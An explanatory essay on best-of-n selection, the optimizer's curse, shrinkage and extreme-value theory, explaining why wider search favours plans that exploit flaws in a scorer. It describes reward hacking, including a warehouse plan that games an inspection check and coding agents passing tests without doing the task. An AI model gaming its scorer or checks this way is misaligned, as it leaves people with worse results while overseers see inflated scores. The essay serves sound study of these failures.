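# Why selecting from more candidate plans concentrates unusual high-scoring options at the top

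## Choosing the best-scoring plan from many

Many automated systems generate several candidate plans, score each one, and carry out the one that scores highest. A language model, for example, can draft eight answers to a question and return the one that a second model rates best. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, study a robot controller that simulates 256 sequences of movements at every step and uses the high-scoring ones to choose the next move. This method can produce better results without improving how the candidates are generated. If one draft in fifty is excellent, a set of two hundred will nearly always include an excellent one.

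A system that chooses the best plan from many needs a way to score them. If the scoring greatly overrates a few plans, those plans can rank above better ones, and a system that considers more candidates is more likely to find them. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what their designers and users want, have based an argument about the dangers of powerful planners on this observation. Decision analysts had already encountered part of the same problem when they ranked projects by estimated value.

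### A warehouse with one rule

Suppose a company asks a planner to cut the cost of deliveries from a warehouse, with the rule that somebody must inspect every shipment before it leaves. A *plan* is anything the planner could choose, which here means a way of running the deliveries but elsewhere could be an answer, a program or a sequence of actions. The *generator* is the process that proposes plans, such as a language model. It proposes each plan with a fixed probability. These probabilities differ between plans, so some plans come up constantly and others once in ten thousand proposals.

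The *scorer* ranks the plans. The company's scorer first rejects any plan that fails a check against a written list of rules. It then estimates each remaining plan's weekly savings in dollars, using a formula that the company's analysts fitted to past delivery records. That estimate is the plan's *score*. The plan's *true value* is how good it is by the managers' standard, which covers the money saved and the harm done if uninspected goods reach customers. The *error* is the score minus the true value.

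*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the score the "proxy reward" and the true value the "true" or "gold" reward. Nobody can look up the true value directly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls it an idealization, which researchers approximate with independently written tests, expert review or another imperfect measure.

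The simplest search is *best-of-n*. The planner draws n plans independently from the generator, scores them all, and carries out only the one with the highest score. The number n is the *search breadth*. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that work this way. A language model drafts two or four plans, and another call to the same model selects one. The agent executes only that plan, because its actions change the environment and it cannot go back and try the others. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* points out that any search of this type can do only as well as the planner's model of the world allows, while users judge the planner by what happens in the real world.

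Two plans score well for bad reasons. The savings formula credits a plan with $350 for every truck trip it removes. That figure is right for the cases in the company's records, where managers dropped one or two trips at a time and the remaining trucks had room to spare. One plan drops twenty trips a week, so the formula credits it with $7,000. But the remaining trucks cannot hold all the goods, so the company has to hire vans at short notice for $6,000, and the real saving is $1,000.

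The other plan concerns the inspection rule, which has become, on the written list, a check that there is one inspection for every waybill (the document that accompanies a consignment). The warehouse ships about 400 orders a day, each with its own waybill and its own $4 inspection. A plan that puts all of a day's orders on one waybill and has someone open one box passes the check and saves about $8,000 over a five-day week. The saving is real, but the managers would rather lose $5,000 a week than ship goods that nobody has looked at, so the plan's true value is minus $5,000.

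Both are *exploiting plans*, plans that score high because of a flaw in the scorer or a gap in a constraint. Fixing one of these problems leaves the other in place. Better cost data would expose the plan that drops trips but would not fix the waybill problem, because the savings estimate there was already accurate.

The word "exploiting" implies no intent. A generator might propose the single waybill only because freight companies combine consignments every day. NIST, the US standards institute, takes a similar position in its 2025 discussion of AI models that cheat on evaluations. It holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of any intent the model may have had.

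### What "unusual" means

In the next table, the warehouse generator can produce only five plans. Real generators can produce far more, but five are enough to show the arithmetic. Wahi uses a five-output model of the same form.

| Plan | Share of proposals | Score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine stops on the same street | 90% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Send the trucks out before rush hour | 9% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
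| Share the vans of a nearby bakery, which return empty each morning | 0.9% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Drop twenty trips a week | 0.09% | $7,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Put a day's orders on one waybill | 0.01% | $8,000 | −$5,000 | $13,000 |

An unusual plan is one that the generator rarely proposes, whether or not it is strange, dishonest or bad. Sharing the bakery's vans is unusual in this sense, and it is the best plan the company could adopt. A generator with more experience of small-town logistics might propose it half the time, and the same plan would then not be unusual.

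A real example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move helped AlphaGo win and overturned long-held ideas about good play. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the chance of anyone using it was 1 in 10,000. In the table, the single waybill is exactly as rare. Rarity alone therefore cannot distinguish a brilliant plan from an exploiting one, and a planner that rejected all rare plans would reject both kinds.

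### Three separate claims

Discussions of wide search tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the next. The first is that the winning plan's score is too high. The second is that different kinds of plan reach the top ranks as the search widens. The third is that the chosen plan's true value falls.

In a simpler warehouse, half of all proposals are new routes, half are new packing methods, and every one would save exactly $2,000 a week. The formula's estimates are off by random amounts of up to $500 in either direction. Among 100 such plans, the best score will average about $2,490, because the top plan is the one with the most inflated estimate. The company saves only $2,000 and is disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this kind of disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse*. But the winner is still as likely to be a route as a packing method, however many plans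 the planner compares, and its true value is always $2,000. Similarly, a formula that adds $1,000 to every score makes all the scores too high but leaves the ranking unchanged. Because an error shared by all plans doesn't affect which one is chosen, Bakshi and Bose look at how much the error varies from plan to plan.

The same five plans illustrate the other two claims as the search widens. No plan scores higher than the single waybill, so it is selected whenever it appears. If p is its share of proposals, the probability that it appears at least once among n independent proposals is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Any other plan is selected when it appears and no higher-scoring plan does. The next table follows from this rule, and its last two columns give averages over many searches of the same breadth.

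| Candidates (n) | Winner is one of the two common plans | Winner is the bakery plan | Winner is an exploiting plan | Average score of winner | Average true value of winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | $2,122 | $2,115 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 8.6% | 1.0% | $2,863 | $2,797 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 53.9% | 9.5% | $4,468 | $3,827 |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 36.8% | 63.2% | $6,360 | $1,900 |
| 10,000 | almost never | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | $7,632 | −$2,793 |

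As the number of candidates grows from 1 to 100, the bakery plan goes from under one percent of the winners to more than half, which benefits the company. A perfect scorer would also produce this kind of shift, since the purpose of searching widely is to find rare good plans. Over the same range, the exploiting plans also win more often and the average gap between score and true value grows from $7 to $641, but the true value keeps rising. So inflated scores don't prove that wider search is doing harm, even if the inflation is growing.

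Exploiting plans can win nearly every search without causing any loss. Suppose the waybill plan is removed from the table and emergency vans are cheap, so that dropping twenty trips saves $5,000 instead of $1,000. At 10,000 candidates, the plan that drops those trips would win nearly every search with a score $2,000 too high, but the company would do exactly as well as with the bakery's vans. Wahi makes the general point that an exploit can raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

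In the table as it stands, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the average score from $4,468 to $7,632, while the true value drops from $3,827 to a loss. *Overoptimization* is the range of search breadth in which the score keeps rising while the true value declines. It occurs only when plans that exploit the scoring outscore the best legitimate plans and are worth less than the plans they displace. Without such plans, the true value can keep rising as the number of candidates grows. Khalaf and colleagues allow for this steady rise and three other patterns: a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a decline from the start.

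The decline happens even though good proposals are plentiful. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) divides best-of-n into a phase that generates candidates and a phase that selects among them. In the warehouse example, the failure is in selection. A pool of 10,000 proposals contains the bakery plan about ninety times, but a different proposal gets the highest score. The scorer is exactly right about 999 proposals in 1,000, so a manager who checked it against a few dozen random proposals would most likely find no mistakes.

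### Independent candidates and candidates that build on earlier ones

Best-of-n draws each plan independently from the same generator, so a wider search only adds more draws. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) classifies such methods as parallel scaling and identifies their main drawback, which is that the planner needs a very large number of draws to get even one good answer when the generator rarely produces them.

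Other searches build on what they have already found. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) compares best-of-n with a software-repair procedure it calls "refine". Each new attempt starts from the best repair so far and the checking program's explanation of why that repair failed, and replaces it only if the new attempt scores strictly higher. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) looked for mathematical constructions using AlphaEvolve, a system that keeps a population of programs. A language model writes altered versions of the better-scoring programs, and the best of those are used to start the next round. Demski similarly distinguishes a filter, which accepts or rejects options in a single pass, from natural selection, which is much more powerful because it repeats.

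The difference affects how a search reaches exploiting plans. A best-of-n planner has to draw the single-waybill plan whole, at odds of 1 in 10,000. A planner that revises its best plan can get there in small steps. It might first put two orders for the same household on one waybill, which few inspectors would mind. This saves one inspection and raises the score, so the planner keeps the revision. The next revision combines the orders for a block of flats, and later ones combine those for a street, then a district. After a dozen rounds, the warehouse has one waybill a day. Each step was a likely proposal given the step before. People build such systems because they can reach good plans in the same way.

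The shares in the first table therefore cannot be relied on once a search builds on its own results, because each round changes what the next is likely to propose. Wahi distinguishes between selection from a fixed generator, repeated revision against a fixed scorer, and a process in which people also repair the scorer as they find its faults. Evidence about one does not apply to the others without further argument. "Wide search" here means many independent candidates from a fixed generator, unless otherwise stated.

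### What different kinds of evidence can show

Given assumptions about how scores and errors are distributed across the plans, we can use probability theory to prove what must happen to the winner's score, the make-up of the top ranks or the true value, but not whether a particular scorer meets those assumptions. The alignment argument extends to planners far more capable than the warehouse's, with far more plans to choose from. Its strength depends on whether such planners would search in this way and whether high-scoring plans that exploit the scorer exist.

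Experiments need a stand-in for the true value, such as a second measure that plays no part in the selection. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents, compares an agent's results on the validation tests that guide its search with its results on held-out tests. A gap between the two is a sign of a program that passes tests without doing the task, and it is evidence about whether the score is too high. To show that the true value falls as the search widens, an experimenter has to vary the search breadth and find that the held-out measure drops. To show that the mix of top-ranked plans changes, the experimenter has to sort the winning plans by kind at several breadths, which takes more work than reading off an average.

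A second comparison helps separate the harm caused by the scorer's errors from harm with other causes. Bakshi and Bose run the same planner twice in a simulator, once with a scorer that learned from human preferences and once with the true reward. If searching harder makes results worse in both runs, something other than the scorer's errors is contributing, such as a planner that looks too few steps ahead. This comparison requires a simulator or a similarly artificial setting, because nobody has a perfect scorer elsewhere.

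Records of wide searches in other fields, such as drug screening and machine translation, are useful because people ran those searches for their own purposes and later found out how the winners turned out. A similar pattern in such a field makes it more plausible that the effect is general. But we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect in an AI planner, which has different scorers and generators.

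## The optimizer's curse: why the winning score is too high

In the simpler warehouse, where all the plans were equally good, the winning score was about $490 too high, even though the formula underestimated plans as often as it overestimated them. Smith and Winkler showed that this also happens when the plans differ in quality. Anyone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate on average, even if none of the estimates is biased upward.

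Smith and Winkler write about decision analysts, whose value estimates correspond to the scores here. An option's true value is what the analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. They compare a $50,000 consulting study with the millions it might cost to learn the true value, in a passage that Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprint. They assume that the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that if the analyst could repeat the study many times on the same option, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel out.

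### The proof and the size of the effect

Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Nobody knows which option b is. If s stands for a score and v for a true value, then

s_w − v_w ≥ s_w − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b

The first step holds because v_b is at least as large as v_w, so subtracting it leaves the same or less. The second holds because w has the highest score. Over many repetitions of the study, the right-hand side averages zero, because option b is the same every time (the true values don't change) and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side is the winner's error, so that error must average zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 essay that goes through the same proof, adds that the winning score is too high on average unless the best option is certain to win.

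The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, equal in size or of any particular shape, but it also doesn't show how large the disappointment will be. To illustrate the size, Smith and Winkler take three options with a true value of zero and estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations. The expected shortfall rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

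Equal options are close to the worst case, because even a small error can put any of them on top. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment drops to 0.54. When they are two standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best one 92% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.21. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases because of a mistake in its simulation. Their 2007 correction shows that the disappointment fades much more slowly than they first reported. Ben-Haim's notes still use the old figures.

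### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists knew of a similar effect in auctions, the *winner's curse*. When several oil companies bid for a drilling lease, each relies on its own estimate of how much oil is there. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, but it is also the most likely to have overestimated, so it pays too much. Smith and Winkler cite a 1971 article on such bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, and took the term "postdecision surprise" from a 1984 article by Harrison and March. The term means the difference between a decision's actual value and its estimated value.

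In a July 2026 post called *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls working independently on nearly the same problem as Smith and Winkler. Gelman's 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", dealt with a tree of many two-way decisions, whereas Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options. Gelman also points out that, despite the word "curse", the optimizer may be deciding perfectly well, and that the mistake is to take the winner's estimate at face value.

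### How the winner's score grows with the search

The highest of n independent draws is below x only if all n draws are below x, so if each draw has probability F(x) of being below x, the highest has probability F(x)^n. For normal draws, there is no exact general formula for the average of the highest, but computers can calculate it numerically, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares the methods. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give a fairly accurate approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

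The average highest score grows without limit but slowly, from 1.54 standard deviations for ten draws to 3.85 for ten thousand. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give 4.86 for a million draws and 6.09 for a billion. They advise against the popular approximation √(2 ln n), which gives 4.29 for ten thousand.

So far the true values have been fixed. In a real search they differ from plan to plan, and a high score can come from a good plan, a lucky error or both. Suppose the true savings of the warehouse's plans are normally distributed, with a mean of $2,000 and a standard deviation of $600. The formula's errors are also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $800, and are independent of the true savings.

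When two independent quantities are added, their variances (squared standard deviations) add too. The scores therefore have a variance of 600² + 800² = 1,000², and a standard deviation of $1,000. True value accounts for 36% of that variance and error for 64%. If both are normally distributed, each extra dollar of score reflects, on average, 36 cents of true value and 64 cents of error. A plan that scores $1,000 above the average is typically $360 better than average and overrated by $640.

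In general, write σ_v for the standard deviation of the true values, σ_e for that of the errors and m_n for the average highest of n standard normal draws. Measured from the average plan, the winner has on average

- a score of m_n √(σ_v² + σ_e²),
- a true value of m_n σ_v² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²),
- an error of m_n σ_e² / √(σ_v² + σ_e²).

The second and third add up to the first. For the warehouse, the formulas give these averages:

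| Candidates (n) | Highest of n standard normal draws (m_n) | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $3,540 | $2,554 | $986 |
| 100 | 2.51 | $4,510 | $2,904 | $1,606 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | $5,240 | $3,166 | $2,074 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | $5,850 | $3,386 | $2,464 |

Comparing more plans increases both the winner's true value and the error in its score. A company that compares 10,000 plans will be badly disappointed by the result but still earn more than one that compares 100, so the optimizer's curse alone is no reason to search less. This conclusion depends on the errors being normally distributed, independent of the true values, and equally spread for every plan. It may not hold if the errors have heavier tails.

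In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a comparison of 30 charities. Their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top charity's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or around 25%, close to the 46 lives and 25% given by the formulas above.

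The highest scorer is often not the best plan available. In the warehouse, score and true value have a correlation of 0.6. With only two plans, the one with the higher score is the better one about 70% of the time. As the number of plans grows, the chance that the highest scorer is also the best plan shrinks towards zero. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a scorer needs a correlation of about 0.78 with true value to rank the best of ten plans first half the time, and about 0.91 for the best of a hundred. With 10,000 plans, a perfect scorer would find one worth $4,310 on average, nearly $1,000 more than the company gets. The company can still choose better plans as the number of candidates grows, even if it misses the best one.

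### When some estimates are much less reliable than others

An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, shows how much it matters whether the errors are equally spread. A planner has ten actions to choose from and an unbiased estimate of the value of each. Five actions are worth +10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100.

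The highest estimate among the five good actions averages 12.3. Each bad action has a 63% chance of scoring below that, since 12.3 is about a third of a standard deviation above its true value of −20. The chance that all five bad actions score below it is 0.63^5, or about 10%, so a bad action wins about 90% of the time. The winner's estimate averages about 99, while its true value averages about −17.

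Choosing by score is worse here than picking one of the ten actions at random, which would get −5 on average. The estimates of the bad actions are too noisy to be informative, and the noise puts those actions at the top.

Options with unreliable estimates can cause this problem even when they are no worse on average. In a second simulation, titotal gave half of the 30 charities errors with a standard deviation of 200 lives and the other half errors with a standard deviation of 50. Both halves had the same spread of true effects. The highest estimate belonged to one of the poorly measured charities 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. A donor who ignored that half and chose the top well-measured charity saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

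### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to stop reading a score as a direct statement of value. The analyst starts with a *prior*, which is a view of how valuable options of this sort tend to be and how much they vary, formed before looking at the scores. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each score. When everything is normal, the revised estimate is a weighted average:

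revised estimate = α × score + (1 − α) × prior average, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ_e / σ_v)²)

A noisier score gets a smaller weight α, which moves the revised estimate closer to the prior average. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. For the warehouse plans, α is 0.36, so a winner that scored $4,510 gets a revised estimate of $2,904, which is what such winners are worth on average. Every score shrinks toward the prior average by the same proportion, so the ranking and the choice of plan stay the same.

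In Yudkowsky's example the choice does change. Suppose the planner knows that actions of this kind average −5 with a standard deviation of 15, as these ten do. A precise score gets a weight of 0.98 and a noisy score a weight of 0.022. The best score among the good actions falls from 12.3 to about 12.0. A bad action's score of 100 falls to −2.7, and it would have to be about 770 to win. The planner now picks a good action almost every time. It still expects 12 and gets 10, because the prior allows for large differences between actions and the five good ones are identical.

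*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that if the prior is correct, the winner's revised estimate is right on average, and choosing by revised estimates yields at least as much true value on average as choosing by raw scores.

The first of these can look like a contradiction, because the raw scores were also unbiased. But raw scores are right on average for options with a given true value, while the person choosing sees only the scores and has to estimate the true values from them. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler on this point, which they call the key issue. Revised estimates are right on average for options with given scores, so choosing based on the scores can't bias them.

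### Errors in the correction

Shrinkage depends on the prior and the assumed spread of the errors, and both can be wrong. Yudkowsky objects that a search over a very wide space of options would find and magnify flaws in these inputs, just as it does with flaws in the scores. In the ten-action example, suppose the planner believes the errors in the noisy estimates have a standard deviation of 10 when it is really 100. The weight on those estimates rises from 0.022 to 0.69, and a bad action wins about 88% of the time, almost as often as with no correction.

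When the search is wide, misjudging the errors of a few rare plans is enough to make one of them the likely winner. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 plans are worth +10, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The remaining plan is worth −20 and its errors have a standard deviation of 100, but the planner assumes 2 for all of them. Shrinkage then does not change the ranking. One of the misjudged plans wins in about 0.4% of searches with ten candidates and about 97% of searches with 10,000.

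How serious this is in practice depends on where the prior comes from. Ben-Haim raises this question about the Bayesian solution and explores looking instead for options that remain acceptable even if the estimates are far off. As titotal points out, an evaluator sees only the estimates, whose spread mixes real differences with errors, and the options with good enough data to separate the two usually need little correction. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse, but it multiplies its estimate for deworming programs by 0.13 because the evidence rests almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment.

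Large internet companies are better placed to choose a prior because they can build one from the huge numbers of randomized trials they run on product changes. Even so, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior when people select on the results. Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor to limit the damage from a wrong prior. In a 2026 version by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, it reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and on real experiments at Meta, even when the data violated many of its assumptions. This is good evidence that a correction can work with an imperfect prior when there are plenty of comparable past cases, but a planner searching for plans that nobody has tried has fewer of them.

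The planner can also get an unbiased forecast without a prior by choosing with one set of estimates and then scoring the winner again with a second, independent set. The second estimate played no part in the choice, so if it is unbiased, it is right on average for whichever plan won. Developers test a machine-learning model on data they didn't use to select it for the same reason. In Yudkowsky's example, a fresh estimate of the winner would usually show that the action is much less good than it looked, though with a standard deviation of 100 it could easily fail to show that the action is harmful. The planner still carries out the same action unless it reconsiders after seeing the new estimate.

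Correcting the forecast and improving the choice are therefore separate tasks. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse from regret and shows that the best correction depends on which of the three the decision-maker wants to reduce.

### Errors that plans share

In most of the calculations above, the plans' errors were independent. Smith and Winkler expected real estimates to have errors in common. Competing plans for developing an oil field, for instance, may all use the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground.

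For example, an analyst might compare two equally good options, with each estimate equally likely to be $500 too high or $500 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner is overrated by $250 on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's error averages zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, and the winner is overrated by the full $500.

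For n equally good plans with normal errors, where the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the expected disappointment is m_n σ_e √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 makes it half what it would be with independent errors, so a planner that assumes independence will correct too much.

This helps only if all the plans share the error. The savings formula's figure of $350 per truck trip is wrong in the same direction for every plan that drops many trips, and it doesn't affect plans that keep them. Such an error raises the scores of one kind of plan relative to the others, and comparing more plans of that kind doesn't average it out.

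## Which kinds of plan reach the extreme scores

A kind of plan can also reach the top without being overrated on average, because its highest scores depend on how much its scores vary as well as on their average. Even a kind that is rare and usually scores badly can fill nearly all the top places if the search includes enough candidates.

### Two kinds of plan with different spreads

Suppose 99% of a generator's plans are ordinary, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are exploiting plans. Most of these fail in ways the scorer penalizes, so their mean score is −2, but a few score very high, so their standard deviation is 2.

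A score of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean for both kinds of plan. The same fraction of each scores higher than that, so exploiting plans make up 1% of the plans above 2, as they do of the whole population. A score of 5 is five standard deviations above the mean for ordinary plans, and about one in 3.5 million scores higher. For exploiting plans it is three and a half standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 4,300 scores higher. Ordinary plans are 99 times as common, but an exploiting plan is about 800 times as likely to score above 5.

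| Score | Plans that score higher | Exploiting share of those plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 in 715 | 4% |
| 4 | 1 in 22,000 | 30% |
| 5 | 1 in 383,000 | 89% |
| 6 | 1 in 3.1 million | 99.7% |

Exploiting plans and ordinary plans are equally common among plans that score above about 4.3. Only about one plan in 62,000 scores that high, so a planner has to compare tens of thousands of candidates before its winner is likely to score above 4.3. The next table gives the chance that the winner is an exploiting plan.

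| Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner is an exploiting plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

Selecting from only a few candidates makes exploiting plans less common, because they usually score badly. An engineer who tested this planner with ten candidates would find that selection had halved the share of exploiting plans, and might conclude that comparing more candidates would reduce it further.

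The reversal follows from the formula for the normal curve. At a score of s, the ratio of exploiting plans to ordinary ones is 0.005 × exp((3s² − 4s − 4) / 8). The s² term appears because the two standard deviations differ, and at high scores it outweighs the other terms. If both standard deviations were 1, the ratio would be 0.01 × exp(−2s − 2), which shrinks as the score rises, so a wide search would almost never choose an exploiting plan.

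Making exploiting plans rarer delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it. If they were 0.1% of proposals instead of 1%, the two kinds would be equally common at a score of about 5.1, which one plan in 2.4 million exceeds. So a filter that removed nine in ten exploiting plans would let the planner consider about 40 times as many plans before the reversal.

As in the warehouse, a change in the make-up of the top ranks doesn't show whether the winner's true value has risen or fallen.

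### How the highest score grows

Whether one kind of plan overtakes another depends on the *tails*, or far ends, of their score distributions. A tail is heavy if extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially, and light otherwise. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the highest of many independent draws. If the distribution of that highest draw settles into a stable shape after suitable shifting and rescaling, the shape must be one of three.

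The *Gumbel* law covers the normal and exponential distributions, among others, and under it the highest score rises slowly. With exponential scores, each tenfold increase in candidates raises the highest score by the same amount, and with normal scores it adds a little less each time. The *Fréchet* law covers tails that follow a power law, where each tenfold increase multiplies the highest score by the same factor. If the chance of a score above x is 1/x², the best of 100 plans typically scores around 10 and the best of 10,000 around 100.

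The *Weibull* law applies to many scores that have a ceiling. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of ten plans falls about 9 points short of the ceiling on average, and the best of a hundred about 1 point short. Which kind of plan reaches the top then depends on how often each kind scores near the ceiling.

These categories don't exactly match the division between light and heavy tails. The lognormal distribution, which often describes incomes, has a heavy tail, but its highest values follow the Gumbel law.

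The theorem also doesn't cover many scorers that produce ties. Suppose 2% of programs pass every test by solving the task and 1% pass by exploiting the tests. Once the search is wide enough to find programs with full marks, a planner that breaks ties at random will pick an exploiting program a third of the time, and widening the search further doesn't change that fraction.

### Competition between correct and wrong answers

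Yano and colleagues apply these laws to problems where every answer is either correct or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one, so they compare the two maximum scores. In their theory, accuracy can approach 100%, zero, or a value in between as n grows without limit.

If scores are normally distributed and there are enough candidates, the top-scoring plan almost always comes from the class with the larger standard deviation, even if that class has a lower mean. The means matter only when the standard deviations are equal. Accuracy approaches a value between 0 and 1 only if the means and standard deviations both match, which Yano and colleagues expect to be very rare. Other distributions require much less similarity between the classes. If both classes have exponential tails that thin out at the same rate, a difference in their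 means changes the final accuracy but doesn't push it to 0 or 1.

The direction at the start depends on something else. Let p be the share of correct answers and q the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. With two candidates, accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which is higher than p exactly when q is more than one half. Combining the start with the eventual outcome gives four typical patterns:

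| | Correct answers have the stronger upper tail | Wrong answers have the stronger upper tail |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer usually outscores a wrong one | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| A wrong answer usually outscores a correct one | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

If ordinary plans count as correct and exploiting plans as wrong, the two-class example belongs in the top right cell. An ordinary plan outscores an exploiting one 81% of the time, so this scorer would do well on a benchmark that uses pairs of answers. But its accuracy in selecting the best plan peaks at about three candidates and then falls towards zero as more are added.

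For this pattern, Yano and colleagues estimate the search breadth at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

In the two-class example, the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 1, so n* is exp(2), or about 7. But an exploiting plan scores highest in less than 1% of searches with seven candidates. The formula is a leading-order approximation that doesn't account for how rare each class is. It applies as if both classes had n members, but a search with seven candidates usually contains no exploiting plans.

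Yano and colleagues also give an equation that allows for rarity, which here gives about 17,000 candidates. This is still too low, since it takes roughly 90,000 candidates for exploiting plans to score highest in half of all searches. The remaining gap arises because the equation approximates the highest of n normal draws as √(2 ln n), which is too high and overstates the lead of the class with the larger standard deviation.

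The simple formula works better as a stopping rule, which is how Yano and colleagues use it. Stopping at seven candidates would keep the exploiting share close to its minimum, but if the search stopped at 17,000, exploiting plans would win about a quarter of the time. They left out the correction for rarity because it barely affected accuracy in their tests.

The formula is also very sensitive to its inputs. n* would be about 3,000 if the standard deviations differed by 0.5 instead of 1, and about 80 trillion if they differed by 0.25. An estimate of the standard deviation mostly reflects scores near the middle, and a distribution can look normal there without being normal in the tail.

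Even when a correct answer eventually scores highest, imperfect scoring makes progress slow. A perfect judge needs only one correct answer among the candidates, and the chance of having none shrinks exponentially as the number of candidates, n, grows. If scores are normally distributed with the same mean for correct and incorrect answers, but a standard deviation 1.2 times as large for correct ones, the theory predicts that the failure rate falls roughly as n^−0.44. Halving the failure rate then takes about five times as many candidates.

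### The average true value at each rank

Many plans are neither simply right nor simply wrong. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, allow any true value and look at how it varies with the rank of a plan's score. A plan's rank, u, is the fraction of the generator's proposals that score lower, and Q(u) is the average true value of plans at that rank. A plan at rank u beats n − 1 rivals with probability u^(n−1), and any of the n candidates could be the winner. The winner's average true value is therefore

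V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

As the number of candidates n grows, the formula puts more weight on the top ranks. With 64 candidates, 47% of winners come from the top 1%. The formula depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

Another candidate changes the result only if it scores higher than the current best. The chance that the best of n candidates ranks below u and the new one ranks above u is u^n (1 − u), which is highest when u is n/(n + 1). So whether the hundredth candidate raises the average true value, V(n), depends mostly on whether Q is still rising near the top 1%. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that V(n) cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls, adding candidates never lowers V(n). If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the best number of candidates is the first at which adding another brings no gain.

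This result requires independent candidates and scores without ties, but it holds whatever the shape of the errors or their relation to true value. The kinds of plan that reach the extreme scores then depend on the shape of Q, which someone has to measure or derive.

Gui and colleagues derive this by assuming that true value has upper and lower limits, and that the score is the true value plus an independent error. Suppose half of all plans are worth 1, half are worth 0, and one of them scores 10. It is either a good plan with an error of 9 or a bad plan with an error of 10. The relative likelihood of the two depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

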